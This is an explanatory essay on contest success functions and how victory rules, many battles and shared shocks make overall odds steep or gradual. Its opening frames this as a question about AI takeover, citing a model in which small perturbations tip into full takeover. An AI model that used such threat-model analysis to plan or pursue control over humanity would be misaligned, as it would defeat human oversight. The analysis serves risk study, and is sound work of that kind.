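# Contests made of many battles: how overall victory odds become steep, and whether an AI takeover would be such a contest

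## What makes victory odds steep or gradual

Many conflicts consist of separate battles, such as the districts in an election, the matches in a series, or the fronts in a war, and some rule turns the local results into an overall winner. Combining results this way can magnify a small advantage. A side with a 55% chance of winning each battle has a 55% chance of winning overall if there is one battle, about 84% if there are a hundred, and more than 99.9% if there are a thousand. These figures assume that the battles are independent and that whoever wins more of them wins overall, with a coin toss breaking any tie.

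A weaker side with a 45% chance of winning each battle has a 16% chance of overall victory across a hundred battles and less than a 0.1% chance across a thousand. So when a simple count of many independent battles decides the contest, a side's overall chance is low if it is a little weaker than its opponent, high if it is a little stronger, and changes quickly in between. Such odds are steep, while odds are gradual if each addition to a side's strength improves its chance only modestly.

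In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Whether the odds are steep or gradual affects whether an AI's chance of success would rise gradually as its capabilities grew or stay negligible and then jump. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an explainer from the AI research group EleutherAI, presents one model with such a jump, in which small perturbations tip the central path into full takeover.

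### Contest success functions

Economists describe the link between strength and victory with a contest success function, a formula that takes the two sides' strengths or efforts and gives each side's probability of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, compare it to a production function, which relates inputs such as labour and machinery to output. In a contest, though, the output is a probability, and more effort by one side lowers the other side's chance of winning. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, calls the function a reduced-form object because it relates initial strengths to the chances of winning without describing how the fight unfolds.

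Write $A$ and $B$ for the strengths of the two sides and $p$ for the probability that side A wins. The most common formula, which the economist Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study rent-seeking (spending resources to win favours such as a government licence), is the ratio form:

$$p = \frac{A^r}{A^r + B^r}$$

Side B's probability has the same denominator with $B^r$ on top. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the denominator and leaves the odds, the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing:

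$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^r$$

The fraction $A/B$ is side A's relative strength, and $r$ is the decisiveness exponent. With $r = 1$, a side twice as strong as its opponent has odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance of winning. With $r = 3$, the same side has odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, and with $r = 0.5$ it has a 59% chance. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) describes decisiveness as the degree to which superior force translates into a difference in success. Hirshleifer had earlier called the same number a "mass effect parameter", and other economists call it a "discrimination parameter" or "effectiveness".

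The parameter $r$ reflects how much luck affects the result. Suppose each side's performance equals its strength multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) explains that a particular probability distribution for the random factor yields exactly the ratio form, with a larger $r$ when there is less noise. The result approaches a pure lottery, in which strength has no effect, as $r$ falls towards zero, while the stronger side always wins, however small its lead, as $r$ grows without limit.

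The output of these formulas can also be read as a share of the prize. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a tutorial on games in which two sides divide their forces over several fronts, uses the function this way, to give the fraction of each front's value that a player receives. This reading suits two firms splitting a market, but not a war for survival, where a side with an 84% chance of winning still has a 16% chance of losing everything.

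### Midpoint and transition width

The midpoint is the relative strength at which a side's overall probability of winning is one half. The transition width, which measures how gradually that probability rises, is the factor by which the side's relative strength must grow to lift it from 10% to 90%.

In a single battle with $r = 1$, a side's chance of victory rises gradually with its relative strength. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, so the side has one ninth of its opponent's strength, while a 90% chance means it has nine times its opponent's strength. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes an 81-fold increase in relative strength. If the opponent's strength stayed fixed, the side would have to double its own more than six times. Along the way, it would have a 25% chance at one third of its opponent's strength, an even chance at equal strength and a 75% chance at three times its opponent's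 strength.

For other exponents, the odds must still grow by a factor of 81. The odds are proportional to relative strength raised to the power $r$, so the width is $81^{1/r}$.

| Decisiveness exponent $r$ | Chance of winning with twice the opponent's strength | Relative strength needed for a 90% chance | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 81 | 6,561 |
| 1 | 67% | 9 | 81 |
| 2 | 80% | 3 | 9 |
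| 4 | 94% | 1.73 | 3 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.25 | 1.55 |

In the plain ratio form the midpoint is always 1, since equal strengths give equal chances. But real contests often favour one side even at equal strength. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, give the example of a defender, who typically has the advantage when both sides hold the same arms. They model this by putting a weight on each side's strength. Suppose the weights give the defender odds of 3 to 1 at equal arms, with $r = 1$. The attacker then needs three times the defender's strength for an even chance, 27 times for a 90% chance and a third of it for a 10% chance. The midpoint has moved from 1 to 3, but the width is still 81. This kind of advantage raises the relative strength the attacker needs without making the transition any more or less abrupt, so we can't infer how steep the odds are from which side is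 favoured.

Some modifications do change the shape. Yu studies headstarts, which give a contestant some chance of winning at zero effort. If a headstart keeps a side's chance above 10% even when it does nothing, the width can't be measured because it has no lower end. Garfinkel and Skaperdas discuss versions that allow a draw, so the two sides' chances of winning add up to less than one.

### When the difference in strength counts

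The main alternative to the ratio form makes the outcome depend on how far apart the two strengths are, whatever their ratio. This is the logistic form:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(B-A)}}$$

Here $k$ is a positive constant that plays a role similar to $r$, and the odds are $e^{k(A-B)}$. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the two forms because he thought the ratio form's implications were not always reasonable.

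His main complaint was that the ratio form rules out peace and surrender, although nations do live at peace and some submit without a fight. Under that form, a side that commits nothing loses everything as soon as its opponent commits anything. Two sides competing for a prize can therefore never settle into mutual disarmament, because if both spend nothing, either could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 100% with the smallest effort. One side also cannot rationally give up while the other keeps spending, because the active side could always spend less and still win.

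The logistic form allows both. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, with $k = 0.04$, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side commits about 66 units of effort and the other commits none, which leaves the other with a 6.7% chance of winning the prize (or a 6.7% share of it). Neither side can do better by changing only its own effort. A later paper, *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, analyzes the full model and finds four types of equilibrium: peace, submission, insurgency and war.

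Hirshleifer's other reason was military. He held that extra forces help most when they take a side from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger, so the probability curve should be steepest where forces are equal. The logistic form meets this condition, but in the ratio form, with the enemy's strength fixed, the curve is always steepest while the side is still weaker than the enemy. For $r = 3$, the steepest point comes when the side has about 79% of the enemy's strength and a one-in-three chance of winning.

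Any claim about steepness depends on which form one picks. Under the difference form, again with $k = 0.04$, a force of 10 against 5 has a 55% chance of winning, 100 against 50 has 88%, and 1,000 against 500 is practically certain to win, although the strength ratio is always 2. The width also shrinks with scale. To go from a 10% to a 90% chance, a side must grow by a factor of about 3.4 against an opponent of strength 100, but only 1.12 against an opponent of strength 1,000. Under the ratio form with a fixed $r$, scale makes no difference.

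Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit clashes under nearly ideal conditions, with an undifferentiated battlefield, full information and weapons that keep working. He expected the logistic form to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and a victor liable to fatigue and distraction. Jia and colleagues note that a logarithm converts one form into the other. In the ratio form, equal multiplications of strength change the odds by the same factor, while in the logistic form equal additions do. The evidence does little to settle which form is right. Jia and Skaperdas describe the empirical literature as small, and the Second World War records in the main data set on battles give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so the logistic form cannot be fitted to them. A good part of the ratio form's appeal is that it is more convenient for studying how odds change with relative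 strength.

### Steep battles and gradual wars

A contest success function can describe one battle or a whole war. A victory rule links the two by determining the overall winner from the battle results. Under the majority rule, the side that wins more than half of a fixed number of battles wins the war. *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) analyses this rule and gives political parties competing across electoral districts as an example of a contest on several fronts. Under the lead rule, the first side to get a set number of battle wins ahead wins the war. Konrad and Kovenock (2005) study this rule in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* for the case where the bigger spender wins each battle. Under the must-win-all rule, one side has to win every battle, while its opponent needs to win only one.

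It is tempting to equate steep odds with many battles and gradual odds with one. Neither half of that is safe.

The odds in a single battle are steep whenever $r$ is large. The limiting case is the set of combat equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, in which each side destroys the other's forces at a rate proportional to its own remaining numbers, and nothing is random. The side with the greater fighting strength always wins, which Hirshleifer identifies as the ratio form with an infinite exponent. If 1,000 units meet 900 of equal quality and neither side gets reinforcements, the larger force wipes out the smaller and has about 436 units left.

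Vandenbroucke (2024), in *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*, applies equations of this type to the whole Pacific War between Japan and the United States, adding reinforcements but not counting separate battles. A simple version reproduces both sides' losses of ship tonnage well, which supports the account of attrition. But we can't use the model to learn how steep the odds of that war were, because Vandenbroucke assumes there is no uncertainty.

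Attrition itself seems to be a sum of many small battles, in which the chance outcomes of thousands of shots average out. The line between one steep battle and many gradual ones therefore depends partly on where the analyst draws the boundaries. The hundred-battle majority contest, with $r = 1$ in every battle, has a transition width of about 1.7. A single battle with $r$ of about 8.5 has the same width, and the two are hard to tell apart from the overall odds alone.

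Having many battles does not guarantee steep odds. If one shared cause, such as a broken code, makes the same side win all hundred battles, then a side with a 55% chance in each still has only a 55% chance overall. The victory rule can also make the odds less steep. If a side must win all of a hundred independent battles, again with $r = 1$ in each, the width is about 22, and adding more battles barely narrows it.

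In an aggregate contest, many battles with largely separate outcomes decide the winner. In a single-draw contest, one uncertain event decides the winner, and the odds of victory rise slowly with strength. This is what people mean when they call a conflict "lottery-like".

Economists already use "lottery contest" to mean something else, the ratio form with $r = 1$, where each unit of strength works like a raffle ticket. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2020) report that most experiments with Tullock's formula set the exponent to one. The term describes the formula for a single contest, not how many such contests make up the whole. Every battle in the hundred-battle example is a lottery contest in the economists' sense, but a side about 30% stronger than its opponent still wins the war nine times in ten.

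## Computing overall odds from per-battle odds

The simplest way to compute overall odds is to give a side the same probability $p$ of winning each battle and treat the battles as independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. Few real conflicts fit this model, because shared causes push many battles the same way, commanders choose where to send their forces, and a side that has fallen behind may fight less hard. The independent case is still the place to start because it isolates the effect of the victory rule.

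The ratio form sets the per-battle odds $p/(1-p)$ equal to $(A/B)^r$, where $A/B$ is the relative strength of the two sides. When $r = 1$, as in all the examples below unless stated otherwise, the per-battle odds equal the relative strength, so a side with $p = 0.55$ is 1.22 times as strong as its opponent.

### Majority rule

Under the majority rule with an odd number of battles, $n$, a side's overall probability $P$ is a binomial sum:

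$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability of one particular sequence with $k$ victories, and the binomial coefficient is the number of such sequences. With three battles and $p = 0.55$, the side wins all three with probability 0.1664 and exactly two with probability 0.4084, so it wins overall with probability 0.575.

| Number of battles | Overall probability at $p = 0.55$ | Multiplier on the exponent near an even match | Transition width |
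|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 1 | 81 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 1.5 | 17 |
| 7 | 0.608 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| 101 | 0.84 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| 1,001 | 0.999 | 25 | 1.18 |

A side with a small edge in each battle is only slightly more likely to win a short contest than a single battle. For example, a team with a 55% chance of winning each game has a 61% chance of winning a best-of-seven series. If a coin toss breaks ties, an even number of battles gives exactly the same overall probability as the odd number just below it, so the calculation for ninety-nine battles also covers a hundred.

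The third column of the table is calculated from how fast the overall odds grow as the per-battle odds grow. When a probability $p$ changes by a small amount $dp$, the logarithm of its odds changes by $dp/(p(1-p))$, and the same formula applies to $P$. At an even match, $p$ and $P$ are both one half, so both divisors are one quarter and cancel in the ratio of the two changes. The multiplier on the decisiveness exponent is therefore the slope of $P$ against $p$ at that point.

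A small rise in $p$ can change the overall result only by flipping a battle that is pivotal, meaning that the other $n-1$ battles have split evenly. There are $n$ battles in which this could happen, so the slope at an even match is

$$n \binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

The approximation uses Stirling's formula for factorials, which puts the chance that a given battle is pivotal at about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, or about 8% for 101 battles. Each battle is less likely to be pivotal as $n$ grows, but $n$ grows faster than that chance shrinks, so the total effect rises with the square root of $n$, and doubling the exponent takes four times as many battles.

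*Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) surveys a game from the economics of contests that provides a check on this derivation. Two equal sides pay for the forces they commit, each battle has $r = 1$, and the side that wins a majority of battles takes a prize. With up to five battles, the game has an equilibrium in which both sides commit fixed forces. With seven or more, it has no such equilibrium, and both sides have to randomise. In a single contest, the fixed-force equilibrium disappears when the exponent passes 2. The formula above gives an exponent of 1.875 for five battles and 2.19 for seven, so the equilibrium disappears in the multi-battle game just where it would in a single contest with the same exponent.

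As a contest moves away from an even match, the overall curve departs slightly from a ratio form and its effective exponent gradually rises. A pure ratio form with an exponent of 8.04 would have a width of 1.73, while the actual width for 101 battles is 1.66. For lopsided contests, computing the binomial sum is safer than relying on the square-root rule.

The French mathematician Condorcet published the underlying result in 1785, long before contest theory, as a theorem about juries. If each juror independently reaches the right verdict with the same probability, the chance that the majority is right tends to 1 as the jury grows if that probability is above one half, and to 0 if it is below. Kalai and Safra, in *Threshold Phenomena and Influences*, make the same point using an election between two candidates, and note that the range of $p$ over which the outcome is in doubt shrinks in proportion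 to $1/\sqrt{n}$. They also show that, for a fixed number of battles and any $p$ above one half, the stronger side does at least as well under simple majority as under any other rule that gives an even chance at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and under which an extra victory never hurts.

### Lead rule

Finding the odds under the lead rule, where a side needs a lead of $m$ battle wins, is the gambler's ruin problem. Two gamblers start with $m$ coins each and stake one coin a round until one has none left, at which point the other is $m$ rounds ahead.

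To find the overall odds, take any sequence of battles that ends with side A ahead by $m$. If side B won $k$ battles along the way, side A won $k + m$, and the probability of that exact sequence is $p^{k+m}(1-p)^k$. Now swap the winner of every battle. The result is a sequence that ends with side B ahead by $m$, and its probability is $p^k(1-p)^{k+m}$. The first probability divided by the second is $\left(p/(1-p)\right)^m$, whatever $k$ was. Every way for A to win has exactly one mirror image in which B wins, and the fighting is certain to end eventually, so the same ratio holds for the totals:

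$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^m = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{rm}$$

A war under the lead rule is itself a ratio-form contest, with $m$ times the exponent of its battles. Unlike the square-root rule for majorities, this result is exact at every level of strength. A side with a 55% chance of winning each battle wins the war 88% of the time if the required lead $m$ is 10, and 98% of the time if it is 20.

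Wars last longer when winning requires a larger lead. In an even match, a battle fought at a lead of $i$ changes the squared lead to either $(i+1)^2$ or $(i-1)^2$. The average of the two is $i^2 + 1$, so each battle adds one to the squared lead on average. The squared lead starts at zero and the war ends when it reaches $m^2$, so the war lasts $m^2$ battles on average. Uneven matches end sooner. With $p = 0.55$ and a required lead of 10, the average is about 76 battles instead of 100.

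In an even match, the lead rule makes the overall odds steeper than the majority rule does for the same average number of battles. A required lead of 8 has an exponent of 8 and takes 64 battles on average. A majority of 101 battles has almost the same exponent but takes about 94 on average, even if the sides stop as soon as one of them has won 51. This is because the lead rule ends one-sided wars early and keeps close ones going. It doesn't contradict Kalai and Safra's result, which concerns a fixed number of battles. The formula depends on $p$ staying the same at every lead, whereas in the tug-of-war that Konrad and Kovenock study, each side chooses its effort anew before every battle.

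### Winning every battle

If a side must win all $n$ battles, its overall probability is

$$P = p^n$$

This rule suits a plan that has many steps and fails if any one of them fails. With 32 steps, a side that has a 90% chance at each step has only a 3.4% chance of completing them all. To have an even chance overall, it needs $p = 0.979$ at each step, or odds of about 46 to 1.

The midpoint is now far from equal strength, but the transition around it is still gradual. The overall chance reaches 10% when the side is about 13 times as strong as its opponent and 90% when it is about 303 times as strong. The width is therefore about 23, compared with 81 for a single battle, 40 for two steps, 29 for four and 25 for eight. It never falls below about 21.9, however many steps there are.

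The exponent tells the same story. Differentiating the logarithm of the overall odds with respect to the logarithm of the per-battle odds gives

$$\frac{n(1-p)}{1-p^n}$$

At the midpoint, where $p^n = \tfrac{1}{2}$, this multiplier equals $2n(1 - 2^{-1/n})$. It is 1 for a single battle and 1.37 for 32 battles, and it approaches $2\ln 2$ (about 1.39) as $n$ grows. Under the majority rule, the corresponding multiplier grows without limit.

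The chance of winning every battle in a long chain depends almost entirely on the expected number of defeats. When side A is much stronger than side B, its chance of losing any one battle is roughly $B/A$. Over $n$ battles it can expect about $nB/A$ defeats, and its chance of winning them all is about $e^{-nB/A}$. Since this chance depends only on $nB/A$, side A can offset a doubling of the chain's length by becoming twice as strong relative to B. Lengthening the chain therefore multiplies all the strength requirements by the same factor, so the ratio between any two of them, such as the transition width, does not change.

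The same curve looks very steep when plotted against $p$, though. The chance of completing 32 steps goes from 10% to 90% as $p$ rises by less than 0.07, from 0.931 to 0.997. The same change in the chance of winning a majority of 101 battles takes a rise almost twice as large, from 0.437 to 0.563. These numbers alone would make the chain look like the steeper contest.

Both descriptions are accurate. The rise from 0.931 to 0.997 cuts the chance of failure at each step from 6.9% to 0.33%, a 21-fold reduction, though it seems small because probabilities bunch up near 1. With $r = 1$, that reduction requires about 23 times the relative strength. Between 0.437 and 0.563, by contrast, a small change in probability requires only a small change in strength. The curve against $p$ is the right one if engineering improvements add a steady amount to per-step reliability, and the curve against relative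 strength is the right one if a side's resources are growing and reliability follows from them through a ratio form.

The chain's curve is lopsided, however. The effective exponent is about 2.5 where the overall chance is 10%, about 1.05 where it is 90%, and much higher than either when the side is far too weak. The chance of winning 32 battles in a row is about one in four billion at equal strength, one in 430,000 at twice the opponent's strength, and one in 1,300 at four times. So the chance rises by many orders of magnitude before it reaches a few per cent, and the side must then become many times stronger again before victory is safe. Someone tracking the logarithm of the probability of winning would see rapid progress long before the side had a serious chance.

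### When one success is enough

For the opponent of such a side, with a chance of $p$ in each battle, the overall probability is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

The strengths are the reciprocals of the previous ones. With 32 battles, the side that needs a single success has an even chance of winning overall at 1/46 of the other side's strength. Its chance rises from 10% to 90% as its relative strength rises from 1/303 to about 1/13, so the width is again a factor of 23.

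A side that must win every battle has what economists call a weakest-link objective, and a side that needs to win only one has a best-shot objective. Hirshleifer coined both terms in 1983. His example of a weakest link was a system of dikes around an island, where one breach causes a flood. Electrical grids, pipelines and computer networks can have the same structure if losing any one component disables the whole.

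Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, modeled this as a game in which each side chooses how much to commit. The attacker gets a prize worth $v_A$ if it wins at least one of $n$ targets, and the defender gets a prize worth $v_D$ if it holds them all. Neither side gets back what it commits. The ratio form with $r = 1$ decides each target independently. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, proved that the game has only one equilibrium.

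The equilibrium depends on whether the defender's prize is worth at least $n - 1$ times the attacker's. If it is, both sides spread their forces evenly over all the targets, and the defender's force at each target is $v_D/v_A$ times the attacker's. The defender then holds the whole network with probability

$$\left(\frac{v_D}{v_A + v_D}\right)^n$$

which is the must-win-all formula with the relative strength coming from the relative value of the prizes. If the defender's prize is worth less than that, the defender surrenders without a fight with probability $1 - v_D/\left((n-1)v_A\right)$. When it does fight, it commits $n - 1$ times the attacker's force at every target.

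With 32 targets, the defender is sure to fight only if its prize is worth at least 31 times the attacker's, and at exactly 31 times it holds the network only 36% of the time. Clark and Konrad also found that with enough fronts the defender's payoff falls to zero, even if it has an advantage on each of them. The chain arithmetic helps explain this, because the relative strength the defender needs grows in proportion to the number of fronts. An advantage that triples its odds at equal force cuts that requirement to a third, but enough extra fronts will outweigh any fixed advantage.

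Kovenock and colleagues also ran the game in a laboratory with 96 students and four targets. The defender's prize was 200 tokens, and the attacker's was 40 in one version and 80 in another. The equilibrium formulas imply that attackers should win 52% of the time with the smaller prize and 74% with the larger one. In the experiment, they won 51% and 68% of the time.

This agreement supports the model less strongly than it appears to, because the model predicted that attackers would attack all four targets, and more than half the time they attacked at most one. The students also overspent in both roles, by 21% to 47% on average. It is unclear whether concentrating on one target reduced attackers' earnings. Attackers who spread their forces over all four targets earned more when the researchers excluded the heaviest overspenders, but there was almost no difference in the full sample.

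The formula $p^n$ assumes that $n$ battles are actually fought, so the odds depend on how the attackers behave. If an attacker puts everything into one target, a defender guarding four places fights in only one, and its chance of survival is its chance of winning that battle against the attacker's full force. Counting every possible point of attack as a separate battle therefore gives the wrong odds for the defender unless the attacker tries them all.

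### Rules in between

Many plans can survive a setback or two, and a little tolerance changes the odds considerably. Suppose a side must win at least 31 of 32 battles. Its overall probability is now

$$P = p^{32} + 32\,p^{31}(1-p)$$

Allowing a side to lose one battle, instead of requiring it to win them all, lowers the midpoint from 46 to about 18 and the width from 23 to about 8. Kovenock and Roberson describe having to win all but one of four or more battles as closer to a weakest-link objective than to a majority. That is a fair description of the midpoint, which is still far from equal strength, but most of the must-win-all rule's extra width is gone.

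The transition narrows further when a side can survive more defeats. For very long chains, the width settles at about 22 if the side can survive no defeats, 7.3 if it can survive one, and 2.9 if it can survive five. This is because luck largely decides whether a side suffers zero defeats or one, even when its strength is well known. When the limit is higher, the number of defeats varies less in proportion to its average.

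Victory rules can also be nested. For example, an attacker might have to win all four campaigns of a war, where each campaign goes to the side that wins a majority of 25 battles. The calculation starts with the overall odds and works down to the individual battles. For an even chance overall, the attacker needs an 84% chance in each campaign, because $0.84^4$ is about one half. The binomial sum for 25 battles gives 84% when the attacker wins each battle about 60% of the time, which requires 1.5 times the defender's strength. Repeating the steps for overall chances of 10% and 90% gives relative strengths of about 1.06 and 2.1, or a width of 2.0.

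So this war has steep odds even though the attacker has to win every campaign. The many battles inside each campaign make its result sensitive to strength, and the requirement to win all four mostly increases the strength the attacker needs. If each campaign were a single battle with $r = 1$, the midpoint would be 5.3 and the width 29. The steepness of a chain's overall odds therefore depends more on how steep the odds of each link are than on the number of links.

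### Which rules produce a sharp threshold

A general theorem covers all of these fixed-length rules and a great many others. Friedgut and Kalai (1996), in *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold*, proved it to answer a question about random networks, in which each possible link exists with probability $p$ and a property such as being connected appears quite suddenly as $p$ rises. Translated into battles, the theorem has these conditions:

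- The battles are independent, and the side has the same probability $p$ of winning each one.
- The rule is monotone, so winning an extra battle never turns overall victory into defeat.
- The rule is symmetric, in the sense that for any two battles some relabelling of all the battles puts one in the other's place and leaves the rule unchanged.

Under these conditions, if the overall chance of victory at $p$ is greater than some small number $\varepsilon$, then it is greater than $1 - \varepsilon$ at

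$$q = p + \frac{c \,\log(1/2\varepsilon)}{\log n}$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. As the number of battles grows, the gap between $p$ and $q$ shrinks to nothing, so the overall chance goes from near zero to near one within an ever smaller range of per-battle probabilities.

The theorem is very general, but it is not much use for calculating the odds of an actual conflict, because the logarithm of $n$ grows very slowly and the constant is not small. Rossignol tried to calculate the constant by following Friedgut and Kalai's steps and got no lower than 5.66. With a constant of about that size, the guaranteed gap for a hundred battles is wider than the range from 0 to 1. The majority rule's gap is much narrower than the guarantee, since it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

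A more serious problem with using the theorem to argue that a conflict has steep odds is that the theorem concerns absolute differences in $p$. When the midpoint lies close to 0 or 1, a tiny absolute difference can correspond to a large ratio of strengths. For example, the must-win-all rule meets all the theorem's conditions. It is monotone and symmetric, and its gap in $p$ shrinks toward zero as the chain grows, but its transition width in relative strength never falls below about 22.

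Kalai and Safra avoid this problem with a stricter definition, which calls a threshold sharp only if the gap in $p$ becomes small compared with the distance from the midpoint to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. For the 32-step chain, the midpoint is 0.021 below 1 and the gap from 10% to 90% is 0.066, about three times as large. The ratio stays close to three as the chain lengthens, so the chain has a coarse threshold by this definition. For a majority of 101, the gap is only a quarter of the distance, and it keeps shrinking as battles are added. The stricter definition agrees with the transition width because, when failure is rare, it compares chances of failure by their ratio, as relative strength does.

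Symmetry matters too, since some battles may count for more than others. If one battle decides everything, as when whoever takes the capital wins the war, adding battles elsewhere doesn't change the odds. Kalai and Safra give a test for the cases in between, based on the Shapley-Shubik power index. A battle's index is the probability that it is pivotal, averaged over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1. The gap in $p$ shrinks to zero as battles multiply if and only if the largest index of any single battle also shrinks to zero. A federation with hundreds of districts would fail the test if one province kept a fixed share of the decisive power however many districts there were.

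The overall odds therefore become steep in terms of strength if, as the number of battles grows, no single battle keeps a fixed share of the power and the midpoint stays at a moderate relative strength. The table gives the results for $r = 1$. For any other exponent, the results are the table's figures raised to the power $1/r$. At $r = 2$, for example, the 32-step chain has a midpoint of 6.8 and a width of 4.8.

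| Victory rule | Relative strength for a 10% chance | Midpoint | Relative strength for a 90% chance | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One battle | 0.11 | 1 | 9 | 81 |
| Majority of 101 battles | 0.78 | 1 | 1.29 | 1.7 |
| Lead of 8 battles | 0.76 | 1 | 1.32 | 1.7 |
| Four campaigns, each a majority of 25 battles, all needed | 1.06 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| At least 31 of 32 battles | 7.6 | 18 | 59 | 7.7 |
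| All 32 battles (a 32-step chain) | 13 | 46 | 303 | 23 |
| At least one of 32 battles | 0.0033 | 0.022 | 0.075 | 23 |

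## Correcting for battles that share a cause

Overall odds become steep mainly because luck in separate battles cancels out, which doesn't happen when the same luck affects every battle. In 101 independent battles, good luck in some offsets bad luck in others, so the share a side wins stays close to its chance of winning each one. If that chance is 55%, the share has a standard deviation of about five percentage points, and the side loses overall only if its share falls at least about one standard deviation below average.

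### One shock common to every battle

In the simplest model with a shared cause, side A wins battle $i$ if

$$\ln\frac{A}{B} + c + e_i > 0$$

Here $e_i$ is the luck specific to battle $i$, and $c$ is a shock that has the same value in every battle of the war. Each is equally likely to help either side.

For any given value of $c$, the battles are independent, and side A's chance in each is above one half exactly when $\ln(A/B) + c$ is positive. Under the majority rule, a long enough war then goes almost certainly to A if that sum is positive and to B if it is negative. As the number of battles grows, A's overall probability therefore approaches

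$$P = \Pr\left(c > -\ln\frac{A}{B}\right)$$

The separate luck has dropped out, so the only remaining randomness is a single draw of $c$. If $c$ follows a bell curve and one standard deviation has the same effect as doubling a side's strength, the transition width never falls below about 5.9, however many battles the sides fight. The same limit applies to the lead rule when the required lead is long.

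The usual measure of how strongly the outcomes of two battles are linked is the pairwise correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the same side always wins both. A correlation of 0.1 is easy to overlook because, in an even match, it raises the chance that the same side wins two given battles only from 50% to 55%.

Even so, it takes away most of the advantage of fighting many battles. The share of battles won has a variance of

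$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

where the first factor is the variance for independent battles. Correlation inflates it by the second factor, so $n$ correlated battles average out luck only as well as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

This effective number never exceeds $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$, 101 battles count for about nine, and a million would count for about ten. In the table, a side has a 55% chance of winning each battle, and both kinds of luck follow bell curves, which are scaled so that a single battle has the familiar width of 81.

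| Pairwise correlation | Effective number, out of 101 | Overall probability, 101 battles | Overall probability, unlimited battles | Narrowest possible transition width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 84% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 76% | 84% | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 66% | 67% | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 62% | 62% | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 57% | 57% | 19 |
| 1 | 1 | 55% | 55% | 81 |

At a correlation of 0.1 between battles, going from 101 battles to an unlimited number raises the probability of overall victory by less than half a percentage point. Even at a correlation of 0.01, the odds of overall victory are no steeper with unlimited battles than with 101 independent ones.

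### What the jury theorems add

Critics of Condorcet's jury theorem have studied the same weakness for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, warns against confusing two kinds of independence. Jurors who vote in secret don't influence one another, but a lying witness can still mislead them all. Likewise, two fronts a thousand miles apart may not affect each other but still fail together because they rely on the same radio. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Independent opinions?* (2013) distinguishes four notions of independent opinion, and which one applies depends on the network of causes behind the votes.

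Jurors' votes can be treated as independent once every cause they share is known. But the theorem also needs each juror to be right more often than not, and under some shared causes, such as a convincing false witness, most jurors will be wrong. In the version of the theorem that allows for this, large juries are no longer infallible. As a jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the shared causes favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. This matches the earlier common-shock result but doesn't assume bell curves.

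Some correlation doesn't matter when there are enough battles. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion about very large juries still holds if the average correlation between votes is small enough. The same is true of battles, because the $\rho$ in the variance formula can be read as an average over all pairs of battles. If bad weather links only the battles within one theatre, that average falls towards zero as the war spreads to more theatres, and the odds keep getting steeper, but a shock that reaches every theatre keeps the average above zero, so the odds stop getting steeper.

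A correlation figure does not settle the overall odds by itself, though. Kaniovski (2008) calculates the highest and lowest reliability a jury can have for a given level of individual competence and dependence, and also finds a family of distributions in which correlation makes no difference. The range can be wide. Here are three wars of 101 battles, each with a 55% chance per battle and a correlation of 0.1 between typical battles:

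- In the common-shock model, the side wins overall 62% of the time.
- Suppose instead that in one war out of ten a shared cause hands every battle to the same side, and the other nine wars have independent battles. The side now wins 81% of the time, and just over 95% if the number of battles is unlimited.
- The encyclopedia describes a model with an "opinion leader", whose judgment each of the others copies with some probability. If each battle has a 32% chance of copying the result of one leading battle, the side wins overall only 55% of the time. The leading battle decides nearly everything.

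A shared cause that shifts the odds slightly in every war widens the middle of the transition. A shared cause that settles a few wars completely leaves the middle steep but stops the odds from ever becoming extreme. In the second example, the weaker side keeps a 4.5% chance no matter how many battles there are.

Shared causes help a side that must win every battle. If each step of the 32-step plan has a 90% chance of success and the steps are independent, the whole plan has a 3.4% chance. Suppose instead that one time in ten, a shared cause decides all the steps together, with the same 90% chance of success, and the steps are otherwise independent. The plan's chance then rises to 12%. The opponent, who needs only one success, is better off when the battles are independent.

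### The 2016 election forecasts

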